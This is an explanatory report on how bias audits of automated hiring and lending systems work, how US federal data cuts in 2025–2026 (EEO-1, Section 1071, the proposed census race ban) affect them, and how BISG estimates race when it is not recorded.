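# How the Loss of Government Data and Audit Access Affects Research on Algorithmic Discrimination

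## What is a bias audit, and what data does it need?

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how an automated system treats or affects groups of people. Employers use automated systems to rank résumés and score video interviews, and lenders use them to decide who gets credit. A system can predict well on average and still fail one group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a credit model that raises a lender's profit while turning away creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Such bias can arise without anyone intending it. A rejected applicant knows only about their own rejection, so detecting the bias requires comparing many decisions across groups.

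A bias audit tests whether an automated system treats or affects groups of people differently. The auditor needs information about those people and some access to the system. In the United States, the federal government has long supplied much of the information about people through household surveys, employer reports and lending records. Since January 2025, it has ended or narrowed some of these collections and proposed to end others. Outsiders' access to systems in use remains patchy. The effect on research depends on which data an audit uses and for what purpose.

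### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law forbids discrimination based on certain characteristics, such as race and sex, which lawyers call protected attributes. The main employment statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces. EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guidance document on hiring software, distinguishes two kinds of violation. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact, which requires no intent, occurs when a neutral test disproportionately excludes a group and the employer cannot show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. For example, if a physical agility test screens out more women than men, the employer must show that the job requires that agility, and may still lose if another test would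 predict performance about as well while excluding fewer women.

Software makes unequal treatment harder to distinguish from unequal results. Even if a developer deletes the column that records sex, the model may still pick it up from correlated features. Ferrara also points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the errors cancel and the final rates match. Results alone therefore do not establish whether a model treats groups equally.

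### A worked example

Suppose an employer uses a tool to screen 200 men and 200 women, and the tool passes 100 of the men and 60 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its assessed members who pass, which is 50% for men and 30% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so the impact ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6.

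The usual benchmark for that number is the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under the guidelines, as they stand in the EEOC's regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact. The tool passed 60 women and would have needed to pass 80 to reach 0.8. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, although the National Law Review reported that no final rule had yet appeared.

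That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove discrimination, and EEOC guidance itself calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". One reason for caution is that a gap can arise by chance. Passing 160 of these 400 people at random would produce a gap of at least 40 between the sexes less than once in ten thousand tries, so chance is a poor explanation here. But if the tool passed 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the impact ratio would still be 0.6, and random selection would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 65% of the time.

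The gap may also come from differences between the applicants. The EEOC guidelines allow for special recruiting that brings in an untypical pool. If the employer had advertised a senior post to women just out of college, for example, the gap might reflect their lack of experience. The tool might also measure something the job requires, and whether it does is the next question in a disparate-impact case.

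A ratio above 0.8 does not rule out adverse impact either. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 50% and 42%, the ratio is 0.84, but chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can still count as adverse impact when they are statistically and practically significant, or when the employer has discouraged some groups from applying.

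Small groups cause the most trouble in practice. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), includes an example audit of a résumé screener. Men and women pass at nearly the same rate, with an impact ratio of 0.979, and the lowest ratio among racial and ethnic groups is 0.84. When the audit combines sex and race, however, the ratio for Native American women is 0.789, just under the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. Seven of the 17 Native American women passed, and one more pass would have raised their ratio to about 0.90.

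The city lets auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data from the ratio calculation if they explain why and still report the group's numbers. Ferrara prefers to replace the fixed threshold with statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group, and to say openly when a group is too small for any verdict. This seems the sounder approach, but only more records can supply the missing information about small groups.

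### The five kinds of data

The impact ratio needs very little: who passed, and who was a man or a woman. Almost every follow-up question needs something more.

| What the audit may need | The question it answers | In the screening example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What information about each person went into the system? | Résumés and test answers |
| Decisions | What came out? | Who passed |
| Outcome labels | Was the prediction right? | How the people hired later performed |
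| Protected attributes | Which people belong to which group? | Each applicant's sex |
| Reference population | How do these people compare with the wider group? | Women's share of qualified local workers |

Inputs such as experience and test scores let an auditor compare similarly qualified applicants. If men and women with the same inputs pass at different rates, an unusual applicant pool becomes a much weaker explanation for the gap. According to Ferrara, auditors in hiring and credit typically have the inputs, the protected attributes and the resulting ranking, but not the formula that produced it. With these data, they can test whether sex is still linked to rank after accounting for the features that legitimately matter.

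Auditors can't compare groups without data on protected attributes such as sex and race. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) notes that most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic records because they never collected them, people declined to answer, or the files are inconsistent. New York's example audit leaves 250 people out of the calculation because their sex or race is unknown. Auditors can estimate some missing attributes, for example with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods.

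Tomar also simulated audits that choose among several ways of repairing a biased model, using records from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey. He hid race and sex labels from the repair methods but kept the full set for measuring the gaps between groups. Hiding the labels changed the recommended repair in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label present but a different random seed, and so a different sample of records, changed it in 53.8%. Missing labels therefore affected the choice of repair less than ordinary noise did. But an auditor who has lost the labels altogether cannot measure the gaps this way, and the experiment itself depended on a detailed federal survey.

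A reference population matters because applicants are a selected group. If a firm's advertisements put women off, the few who apply may pass at the same rate as men, and the impact ratio will show no disparity. Detecting the problem requires knowing how many qualified women could have applied. The EEOC guidelines allow agencies to make a similar comparison when an employer has kept no records of a test's impact. Agencies may then infer adverse impact if the employer has too few members of a group compared with the "relevant labor market". Government statistics are the usual source for describing that market.

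### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates ignore whether the system was right. Outcome labels, the records of what later happened, make two further measures possible.

The false-positive rate is how often the system predicts an event for people to whom it does not happen. In lending, where the event is default, this is the share of borrowers who did not default whom the model had marked as likely defaulters. For a group *a*, it is Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = *a*), where Ŷ is the prediction, Y is the actual outcome and A is the protected attribute. Calibration instead concerns outcomes among people with the same score. If a score is calibrated across groups, about 70% of people with a 70% risk score default, whichever group they belong to.

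Calibration and equal error rates both sound fair, but they can conflict. Suppose a model gives borrowers either a high score, meaning 70% of such borrowers default, or a low score, meaning 20% do, and these rates are accurate for two groups of 1,000 borrowers. In group A, 500 people default. For the scores to be accurate, 600 people must have the high score, and 180 of them will repay, which is 36% of the group's 500 reliable borrowers. In group B, only 300 people default, so 200 have the high score and 60 of them repay, about 9% of the group's 700 reliable borrowers. The scores are equally accurate for both groups, yet a reliable borrower in group A is about four times as likely to have the high score. As Ferrara summarises, Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Chouldechova proved that when groups' underlying rates differ, no predictor can be calibrated and also have equal error rates,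 except in highly restrictive cases. An auditor therefore has to choose a measure and defend the choice, and needs outcome labels to calculate either one.

Outcome labels are also the data most likely to be incomplete, even inside the company. An employer learns how the people it hired performed, and a lender learns whether its borrowers repaid, but neither learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. Those applicants may be the people the audit is about.

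### Who chooses the question, and who may publish

Much of this data sits with the system's owner, so the auditor's relation to the owner matters a good deal.

| Type of audit | Who chooses the question | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The owner | The owner |
| Commissioned | The owner, or a law that makes the owner hire an auditor | Usually the owner, unless a law or contract requires more |
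| Regulatory | A public agency, within its powers | The agency, within confidentiality rules |
| Independent | The auditor | The auditor |

Companies use internal audits to improve products, check compliance and limit damage to their reputations. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outsiders do not regard these audits as credible or independent. An outside auditor carries out a commissioned audit, but the contract typically sets the scope of the work (Cen and Alur, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

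New York City's law makes commissioned audits more demanding by prescribing the minimum calculations and requiring employers to post a summary with the numbers for every group. DCWP calls the person who does the audit an "independent auditor", meaning someone who was not involved with the tool and has no job with, or financial stake in, the employer or vendor. Yet Cen and Alur class these auditors as external, their word for outsiders whom the audited organisation hires. In the stricter sense, an independent audit is done by someone the tool's owner neither employs nor pays, such as an academic, a journalist or a civil-rights group.

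Writers use these labels differently, so it helps to check their definitions. *AI auditing* (2024) counts anyone with a contract, including a hired firm, as an internal auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people call a paid consultant's work a "third party" audit, although the payment may disqualify it as external oversight. The labels also reflect a trade-off between independence and access. Independent auditors choose their questions according to the needs of the people they serve, but *AI auditing* finds that they typically struggle to get the necessary information and work without legal protection. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires formal access for the audits it proposes, which would exclude most journalists.

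### Losing the data, or losing sight of the system

*Pragmatic auditing* (2024) distinguishes who the auditor is from how much access the auditor has. Data about people are a third matter, and a researcher can lose them while keeping full access to the software.

One example is the EEO-1 report, which larger US employers file each year to count their workers by job category, race and sex. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). If the proposal becomes final, it will end this yearly source of data on who works where, though it will not restrict testers' access to hiring tools. New York's rule, which uses the EEO-1's racial and sex categories, will then refer to a report that employers no longer file.

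A researcher can also have excellent demographic data but no access to the system they want to audit. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) works around this by training a simple statistical model on public datasets to stand in for an employer's applicant-tracking software, then auditing the model by sending it queries. This can show that an auditing method works, but not whether any real employer's software discriminates.

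Losing either data or access can stop an audit, though some audit designs need less of one or the other. A tester with black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs but not the workings, can submit invented applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex. The tester assigns the attribute, so the test doesn't require records of real people. The results are evidence of how the tool treats matched applications, but to estimate how many real women it turns away, the tester also needs data on who applies. Mortgage researchers can study lenders' decisions without access to their software, because the application-level records that lenders publish under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA data) list each decision with the applicant's race and sex. If those records lost detail, researchers would lose information about both the decisions and the applicants' race and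 sex.

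## Which US government data has been removed, and which remains?

The most frequently quoted figure, "3,000 datasets removed", comes from data.gov, the federal government's online data catalogue, whose counter fell by roughly 3,000 entries in the first weeks of the second Trump administration. The counter is a poor measure of loss, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* explains. Entries come and go whenever agencies reorganise their websites. In early spring 2025, Harvard's Library Innovation Lab saw the catalogue gain 6,000 entries in one month and lose 2,000 the next. A single dataset can also have many entries, because the catalogue can list each file of a survey separately. The American Community Survey alone could account for hundreds.

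### A better count

The group dataindex.us monitors federal data and keeps a more careful tally, the Federal Data Terminations Tracker. It counts data products rather than individual files, so the 350 series that the government has discontinued within the Producer Price Index count as one loss. Every entry needs primary evidence, such as an agency notice or a regulatory filing, and data that went offline and later returned do not count. By this count, agencies had terminated 28 data products as of July 2026.

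The number depends on judgement calls. Every administration retires some statistics, and the group tries to count only losses beyond the usual ones. It excluded GDP for metropolitan areas from the count because the Bureau of Economic Analysis gave technical reasons for dropping it and still publishes the county figures users need to calculate it. It counted a discontinued survey of mink farms, although the industry is shrinking, because COVID had passed between animals and people on such farms.

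The true total is probably somewhat higher than 28. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, agencies must invite public comment before they substantively change a survey or form. They do not have to do so before ending one, unless a regulation requires the collection. Some collections therefore stop without announcement, and the Tracker can list only those that somebody notices and documents.

The number of datasets that agencies have ended outright is unlikely to be in the thousands, though. An earlier tally, the Federation of American Scientists' *In Remembrance of Dearly Departed Federal Datasets*, also put the number in the dozens. The Federation published both tallies, so they are not independent, but it argues for more federal data and has little reason to understate the losses.

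Few of the terminated data products that the Federation of American Scientists names have much to do with discrimination. They include a mink survey, a farm labour survey and a database of costly weather disasters. Agencies have also removed variables from hundreds of continuing datasets, most often gender identity, sexual orientation, race and ethnicity. These deletions matter more for bias audits because the missing variables are often the protected attributes.

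### What agencies ended, cut and restored

Among the ended collections, the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database, which held misconduct records from federal law-enforcement agencies, is closest to this report's subject. The government shut it down, though the Tracker cites the Congressional Research Service for this rather than the agency responsible. Outsiders have rebuilt some other discontinued products from public inputs, but they cannot rebuild this one because the agencies hold the records internally.

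The clearest deletion in employment data is from FedScope, the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) public portal for data on the federal workforce. In March 2025, OPM removed race and ethnicity from it. The portal still has other workforce data, but researchers can no longer use it to find out what share of an agency's employees are Black.

Agencies have removed far more questions about sexual orientation and gender identity. On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an executive order ending federal recognition of transgender, nonbinary and intersex identities, and agencies began removing the questions. The Williams Institute's *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (2026) identified about 360 collections that lost at least one such measure between January 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 338 lost gender identity measures. At least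 60 lost sexual orientation measures, whose removal the order did not explicitly require. In 23 collections, agencies removed sexual orientation, gender identity or both from questions about the motive for a biased act, so respondents can no longer report discrimination on those grounds.

Sexual orientation and gender identity are protected attributes in federal employment law because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that Title VII's ban on sex discrimination covers gay and transgender workers.

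"Collection" here covers national surveys, administrative forms, government-funded research studies and the monitoring of public programmes. The 360 is therefore not comparable with the Tracker's 28, and auditors would never have used many of the forms as a benchmark. The direction is still clear, since by July 2026 an inventory that the institute compiles with the Movement Advancement Project listed more than 400 datasets.

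In 300 of the 360 cases, agencies filed what the Paperwork Reduction Act system calls a "non-substantive change request" with the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which involves no public comment. Only 34 collections went through formal notice and comment, although deleting a group is a major change for anyone who compares groups.

The Bureau of Prisons stopped reporting inmates' gender identity in an online report overnight. No one had archived the report, so outsiders cannot compare the data from before and after the change to see how the bureau reclassified people.

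Most of the data that agencies took offline in early 2025 to comply with the first executive orders is available again, but some of it is no longer kept current. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) restored its Social Vulnerability Index, which ranks neighbourhoods by how badly a disaster or outbreak would affect them, under a court order but no longer updates it. By May 2026, the gender identity fields were back in the historical files of the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, but the survey no longer includes the question.

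The CDC's Pregnancy Risk Assessment Monitoring System, a survey of new mothers, fits none of these categories. It still collects data, but the federal government no longer publishes the results, and the survey no longer receives standardised national weights, the multipliers that make a sample represent the population.

Three larger changes involve formal rulemaking, which takes months and leaves a public record. The rule on small-business lending is final, but the plans to end the EEO-1 report and to drop race from the census are still proposals.

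### EEO-1: still required, at least on paper

The EEO-1 report dates from 1966. According to Greene, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, must file this yearly headcount, which uses ten broad job categories. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the requirement covers tens of thousands of private employers. In 2016 the EEOC moved to add pay data to the report, but in 2020 it dropped that part as too burdensome for its practical use, leaving only the headcount.

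The EEOC could make those earlier changes through the paperwork-clearance process, but ending the report takes a rulemaking to delete the requirement from the agency's regulations. The EEOC sent its plan to the White House for review on 14 May 2026, and the review ended on 9 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Rescission of Data Collection Leaves White House Review* (2026). The commissioners voted for the proposal on 21 July.

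The proposal that the EEOC (2026) published two days later would rescind the requirements for six reports, EEO-1 to EEO-6. EEO-1 covers private employers, and the other five cover apprenticeship programmes, unions, state and local governments, schools, and universities. The agency argues that collecting race data from every large employer, without a complaint to investigate, may be unconstitutional and is not worth the cost. It scheduled a public hearing for 11 August and took comments until 24 August.

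The EEOC had not issued a final rule by early December 2026, so covered employers must still file EEO-1 reports. Foley & Lardner's *EEOC Moves Forward with Proposal to End EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) advised employers not to change their data collection or record-keeping based only on a proposal.

The duty to file may already be weaker in practice. The regulations require employers to file by 30 September each year, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Proposes Rescission of Annual Reporting Requirement* (2026), but employers can file only when the agency opens its portal. In May 2026 the EEOC did not announce the opening of that year's cycle, and ten Democratic members of Congress wrote to ask what it planned. It is unclear whether the agency has collected the reports since. If it has not, the yearly series already has a gap, even if the rule stays in place.

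The proposal would also end the requirement that employers keep the records behind the reports, so some might stop recording their workers' race. The EEOC could still demand records from a particular employer during an investigation, but researchers cannot. For more than forty years, they could consult the agency's yearly tables of totals from the reports, *Job Patterns for Minorities and Women in Private Industry*.

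FedScope no longer includes race data, so a final rule would leave researchers relying on household surveys to learn who works in which occupation. The public files of those surveys do not name employers, so they could still describe the local labour market for an audit but not show whether a particular firm's workforce resembled that market.

### Section 1071: a final rule, much narrower than the old one

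Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to record credit applications from small, women-owned and minority-owned businesses. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a broad rule to implement this requirement, but lawsuits and postponed deadlines kept the rule from taking effect. On 1 May 2026 the CFPB published a final rule to replace it. The law firms Steptoe (2026) and Cooley (in *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*) describe how the two rules differ.

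| | 2023 rule (never in effect) | 2026 rule (final) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders covered | About 2,500 | About 280 |
| Covered loans that bring a lender in | 100 in each of two years | 1,000 in each of two years |
| Largest business counted as small | $5 million in yearly revenue | $1 million in yearly revenue |
| Merchant cash advances, farm loans, loans of $1,000 or less | Included | Excluded |
| Loan price, reasons for denial | Required | Dropped |
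| Application method and recipient, number of workers | Required | Dropped |
| Detailed racial and ethnic subgroups, LGBTQI+ ownership | Required | Dropped |

A merchant cash advance is a lump sum that a business repays out of its future sales. The 2026 rule also exempts lenders in the Farm Credit System, a national network that finances agriculture.

Because the CFPB was carrying out an act of Congress, it could shrink this collection but not abolish it. The fields listed in the statute remain, including the owners' race, ethnicity and sex and the lender's decision. Researchers will be able to compare approval rates between groups, but not to see whether Black owners paid more for their loans than white owners did, or whether lenders gave the two groups different reasons for denial. Steptoe, writing for lenders, says that removing prices and denial reasons reduces their fair-lending risk,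 which suggests those fields would have been useful for detecting discrimination.

The number of covered lenders falls by almost 90%. The share of loans that go unreported is probably smaller, since the remaining lenders are the biggest. Each makes at least 1,000 covered loans a year, so together they make at least 280,000. But Steptoe expects the higher threshold to exclude many regional banks, online lenders and lending platforms. Losing their data would hurt research on algorithmic discrimination, because online lenders tend to rely heavily on automated decisions.

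The records may also be missing more demographic answers. Under the 2023 rule, regulators would have treated a low response rate to the demographic questions as a sign that the lender was discouraging answers. The new rule still requires lenders to have reasonable procedures for getting responses, but, as Cooley notes, a low response rate is no longer automatically treated as a sign of discouragement.

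Researchers have not lost any existing data, because no lender ever reported under the 2023 rule. They will eventually gain a dataset, but it will contain much less than the 2023 rule promised and arrive much later. Lenders start collecting data on 1 January 2028 and report it to the CFPB in 2029. The CFPB has postponed any decision about publication until it has at least a year of data, so no records can become public before 2029. It has not committed to how much detail it will release.

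### The 2030 census: a proposal to stop asking about race

Every US census since 1790 has recorded race in some form. On 10 September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to end the practice. The proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), would bar questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the short census form and "any other questionnaire used for the enumeration of the population". The Bureau's stated reason is that the count should be colourblind. The proposal would also leave noncitizens without a green card out of the totals that decide each state's seats in Congress.

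The public initially had 33 days to respond, until 13 October, but the Bureau extended the deadline to 2 November. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a consortium formed in response to the proposal, counted 149,928 comments. Most opposed the rule, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). Forty-five House Republicans wrote in support.

The Bureau had not published a final version of this rule by early December either. In November it was still working through the comments. Its field test, which ended on 31 August, still asked about race and ethnicity in the same words as in 2020, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

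Congress, the courts or a new president could still stop the change. The Bureau must send Congress the census topics by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later, and Congress has the final say over the count. Michigan Public expects lawsuits. A new president could reverse the plan after taking office in January 2029, but would have little time because the Bureau is scheduled to begin printing that year.

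Even if the rule survives, the effect on data is some years off, because the 2020 census remains the latest full count by race until the 2030 results come out. After that, the damage would extend to other surveys, since statisticians weight nearly all of them to census totals. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* uses heart disease to show why totals matter. In 2023, it killed about 85,000 Black and 520,000 white Americans. The death rate was 21% higher among Black Americans, which can be calculated only if the size of each population is known.

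### Is the American Community Survey affected?

As worded, the proposed ban would not directly affect the American Community Survey, which is a sample survey and not part of the enumeration. The survey still asks about race and ethnicity. Bias researchers use it for reference populations and for its microdata, the records of individual people and households. Two other decisions from 2026 do affect the survey.

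The less damaging one concerns the survey's racial and ethnic categories. In 2024 OMB revised the government's standards for data on race and ethnicity for the first time since 1997. The new standards combine the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin and add a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, whom federal statistics otherwise count as white. The Census Bureau had planned to adopt the new standards in the 2027 survey, but it said in a notice dated 11 May 2026 that it would keep the 1997 ones (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*, 2026). Agencies now have until 28 September 2029 to update their forms.

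This withholds an improvement without removing anything from the existing survey. But an auditor who wants to know whether a hiring tool rejects Arab Americans more often than other white applicants will still have no matching federal category. Many Latino respondents will also keep choosing "some other race", which makes the figures for the named groups less precise.

More seriously, by August 2026 the Commerce Department had banned two methods that the Census Bureau, which is part of the department, had used to protect people's privacy in its published data, according to Georgetown CCF's *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). Both are forms of "noise infusion", which means making small deliberate changes to the records. In 1990, 2000 and 2010 the Bureau swapped the records of similar households in nearby places. In 2020 it used differential privacy, which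 adds a calculated amount of random error.

Without adding noise to its data, the Bureau has to protect people's privacy by publishing less. Its own tests found that outsiders could identify more than 52 million people in the 2010 census by linking the published results to commercial data. Georgetown CCF says that adding noise is often the only way to release records as detailed as the survey's microdata. The Bureau has announced a delay to the 2025 survey data but has not said how long it will be. The delay may harm bias research more in the next few years than the census proposal, which would change nothing before 2030.

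### What remains

Mortgage data is the most important data that remains. On 31 March 2026 the CFPB released the 2025 Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) records of about 4,768 lenders (Orrick, *CFPB announces 2025 HMDA mortgage lending data now available*, 2026). That is about 17 times as many lenders as the small-business rule will cover. The CFPB edits the records to protect borrowers' privacy, but anyone can download them. The Act requires lenders to report and disclose this information, so the CFPB can change the details by rule, but only Congress can end the collection.

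Health statistics also still include race and ethnicity for now. The Federation of American Scientists lists three large sources: the national system of birth and death certificates, the yearly state surveys of chronic disease and health behaviour, and the reporting system for fatal overdoses. Researchers who audit medical software can still use these sources to describe the patients the software should serve. When an agency stops collecting data, its earlier files usually stay online.

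Having those files does not guarantee that agencies will produce new ones. The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies have lost staff, contracts and scientific advisers, so a dataset may decline in quality or arrive late without anyone deciding to end it. A count of terminated datasets would not include these cases.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Dataset | Change | Status | Date |
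|---|---|---|---|
| National Law Enforcement Accountability Database | Government shut it down | Ended | Listed as ended in July 2026 |
| FedScope (federal workforce) | OPM removed race and ethnicity | Columns deleted | March 2025 |
| About 360 federal collections | Agencies removed gender identity, sexual orientation or both | Columns deleted | January 2025 to January 2026 |
| Household Pulse Survey | Gender identity fields removed | Back in historical files; no longer asked | By May 2026 |
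| CDC Social Vulnerability Index | Taken offline | Restored by court order; no longer updated | As of July 2026 |
| Pregnancy Risk Assessment Monitoring System | No federal publication or standard national weights | Collection continues | As of July 2026 |
| EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports | EEOC would end all six | Proposed; duty to file EEO-1 remains | Vote 21 July 2026; comments closed 24 August |
| Section 1071 data | Fewer lenders, loans and fields | Final; collection not yet begun | Rule 1 May 2026; collection from 1 January 2028 |
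| 2030 census | No questions on race, ethnicity or sexual orientation | Proposed | Published 10 September 2026; comments closed 2 November |
| American Community Survey: questions | New racial categories dropped from 2027 survey | Still asks race and ethnicity, under 1997 standards | 11 May 2026 |
| American Community Survey: 2025 data | Release delayed after ban on noise infusion | No release date announced as of August | August 2026 |
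| HMDA data | None to the yearly release | Available for about 4,768 lenders | 31 March 2026 |
| Birth and death certificates, state health surveys, overdose reports | None to race and ethnicity | Available | Mid-2026 |

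## How is disparity measured when race or sex is not recorded?

Many lenders do not know their applicants' race because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars them from collecting race or ethnicity for loans other than mortgages (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). Without this information, a lender cannot use race directly, but it also cannot easily check its decisions for racial gaps. Mortgage lenders must ask applicants their race, and some small-business lenders must start asking in 2028. For credit cards, car loans and student loans, lenders may ask applicants to volunteer their race for compliance checks.

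Other obstacles are more practical. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) explain in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that health plans lack race data on most of their members because collecting it is expensive and people fear discrimination. California, like most states, does not record voters' race at registration, so *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) has to estimate it in its case study of Los Angeles.

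Sex is usually easier to estimate than race because most first names are given mainly to one sex. The Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) includes national counts of first names by sex. The standard proxy method for race is BISG, which estimates it from surname and address. The CFPB used BISG to support a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement. Xin and colleagues report that insurance regulators in Colorado and New York now contemplate using similar estimates to test insurers' models.

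### Estimating race from a surname and an address

BISG starts from the racial make-up of everyone with a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. Bayes' rule gives:

Pr(race | surname, place) ∝ Pr(race | surname) × Pr(place | race, surname)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The auditor calculates the product for each race, then divides by the sum so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

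No public table gives the last term, so BISG makes an assumption. Within each racial group, it treats surname and place of residence as unrelated. The surname then drops out of the last term:

Pr(race | surname, place) ∝ Pr(race | surname) × Pr(place | race)

Both remaining terms come from the census. For the first, the Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of every surname shared by at least 100 people. The latest edition, published in April 2026 and based on the 2020 count, lists about 156,600 surnames that cover roughly 90% of the population. For the second, the auditor takes the census count of each group in a block or tract (a small neighbourhood) and divides it by the group's national total.

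Suppose that half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and that the applicant's neighbourhood holds 0.002% of the country's Black residents and 0.0005% of its white residents. BISG multiplies the surname and neighbourhood figures for each race, giving 0.5 × 0.002 for Black and 0.5 × 0.0005 for white. The first product is four times the second, so BISG estimates an 80% chance that the applicant is Black.

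This neighbourhood has more white residents than Black ones, about 960 compared with 800 based on the 2020 population totals. The estimate is still 80% because the surname term already reflects the much larger number of white people in the country. The second term only adjusts for the neighbourhood's share of each group's national population, which is four times as large for Black people.

The assumption that surname and address are unrelated within a racial category does not hold exactly. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, give the example of Asian Americans. Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese families often have different surnames and tend to live in different areas, so a surname can help predict a person's address even within the "Asian" category. Relatives who share a surname may also live near one another.

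A common extension, BIFSG, multiplies the product by a third term, Pr(first name | race), and also assumes that first name is unrelated to surname and place within each group. The Census Bureau did not publish racial distributions for common first names until the 2020 tables, which list about 53,600 names.

### What would a census without race do to BISG?

Suppose the neighbourhood in the example changes until it holds 0.001% of each group, or about 400 Black and 1,900 white residents. Living there no longer helps to distinguish the two groups, so the right estimate for the applicant is 50%. An auditor who still uses the old counts will expect 80 of every 100 applicants with that surname and neighbourhood to be Black, when about 50 are. A larger sample of applicants would not correct this error.

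BISG already has this problem late in each decade, but a new census then updates the counts. If the 2030 census does not ask about race, the next full update could not come until after the 2040 census.

Losing the neighbourhood counts would be the more manageable problem. The American Community Survey, which the proposal would not change, covers small areas by averaging five years of answers. But its figures are estimates from a sample, so they cannot match a full count block by block. Like other surveys, it also depends on census totals. According to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026), the Bureau might instead fill in people's race from government records, but the proposal does not specify whether it would.

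The surname table would be harder to replace. According to the Census Bureau's *Last Name Data From the 2020 Census* (2026), the Bureau has built it from full census results since 2000. A sample survey would include too few people with each uncommon surname. In a 1% sample, a surname shared by 100 people would appear about once. Auditors would probably keep using the 2020 table, which would slowly become less accurate as people immigrate and marry across racial lines. It would also lack any surname that became common through immigration after 2020.

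*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) offers a partial substitute by replacing the surname table with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can generate. The method groups similar names into clusters and checks how the frequency of each cluster varies with the racial make-up of different places. If a cluster is common mainly where many Asian people live, people with those names are assigned a higher probability of being Asian. The method performed about as well as ordinary BISG on voters in Florida and North Carolina. However, its main version requires data on the racial make-up of each place. A second version works without those data but requires better lists.

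Auditors could therefore still use BISG if the census did not record race, but the estimates would get gradually worse from the early 2030s, especially in neighbourhoods that change quickly.

### How accurate are the estimates today?

The best recent tests use voter files from Southern states that record each voter's self-reported race. *STRATA* (2025) puts BISG's overall error rate on Florida voters at 15.1%. That average does not show the large differences between groups that Dasanaike (2026) found in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, which tested BIFSG on more than 38 million voters in six states.

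| Voters' own description | Women classified correctly | Men classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

Marriage explains much of the difference in accuracy between men and women. Most married women in the United States take their husband's surname, so a surname-based method partly measures the husband's race. About 13% of the Asian women in the data shared a surname with a partner of another race. When Dasanaike left these women out, the accuracy gap between Asian men and women fell from 9.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

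A more direct test used North Carolina files from 2005 to 2026, which show the surnames women had before they changed them. Among Hispanic women who shared a surname with a partner of another race, the method classified 10.9% correctly using their current surname and 50.6% using their earlier one. For Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%.

This matters for audits that combine race and sex, as New York City's rule on hiring tools requires. The effect on a measured rate depends on how common such surnames are in the group, how often the method misses the women who have them, and how much those women's outcomes differ from other women's. Suppose 13% of a lender's Asian women applicants have such a surname, and the method assigns those women a 10% chance of being Asian and the others a 60% chance. If the lender approves 80% of the women with such surnames and 70% of the others, the true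 approval rate is 71.3% and the estimate is 70.2%. An error of one point would rarely change an audit's result, but the error grows in proportion to the difference in outcomes.

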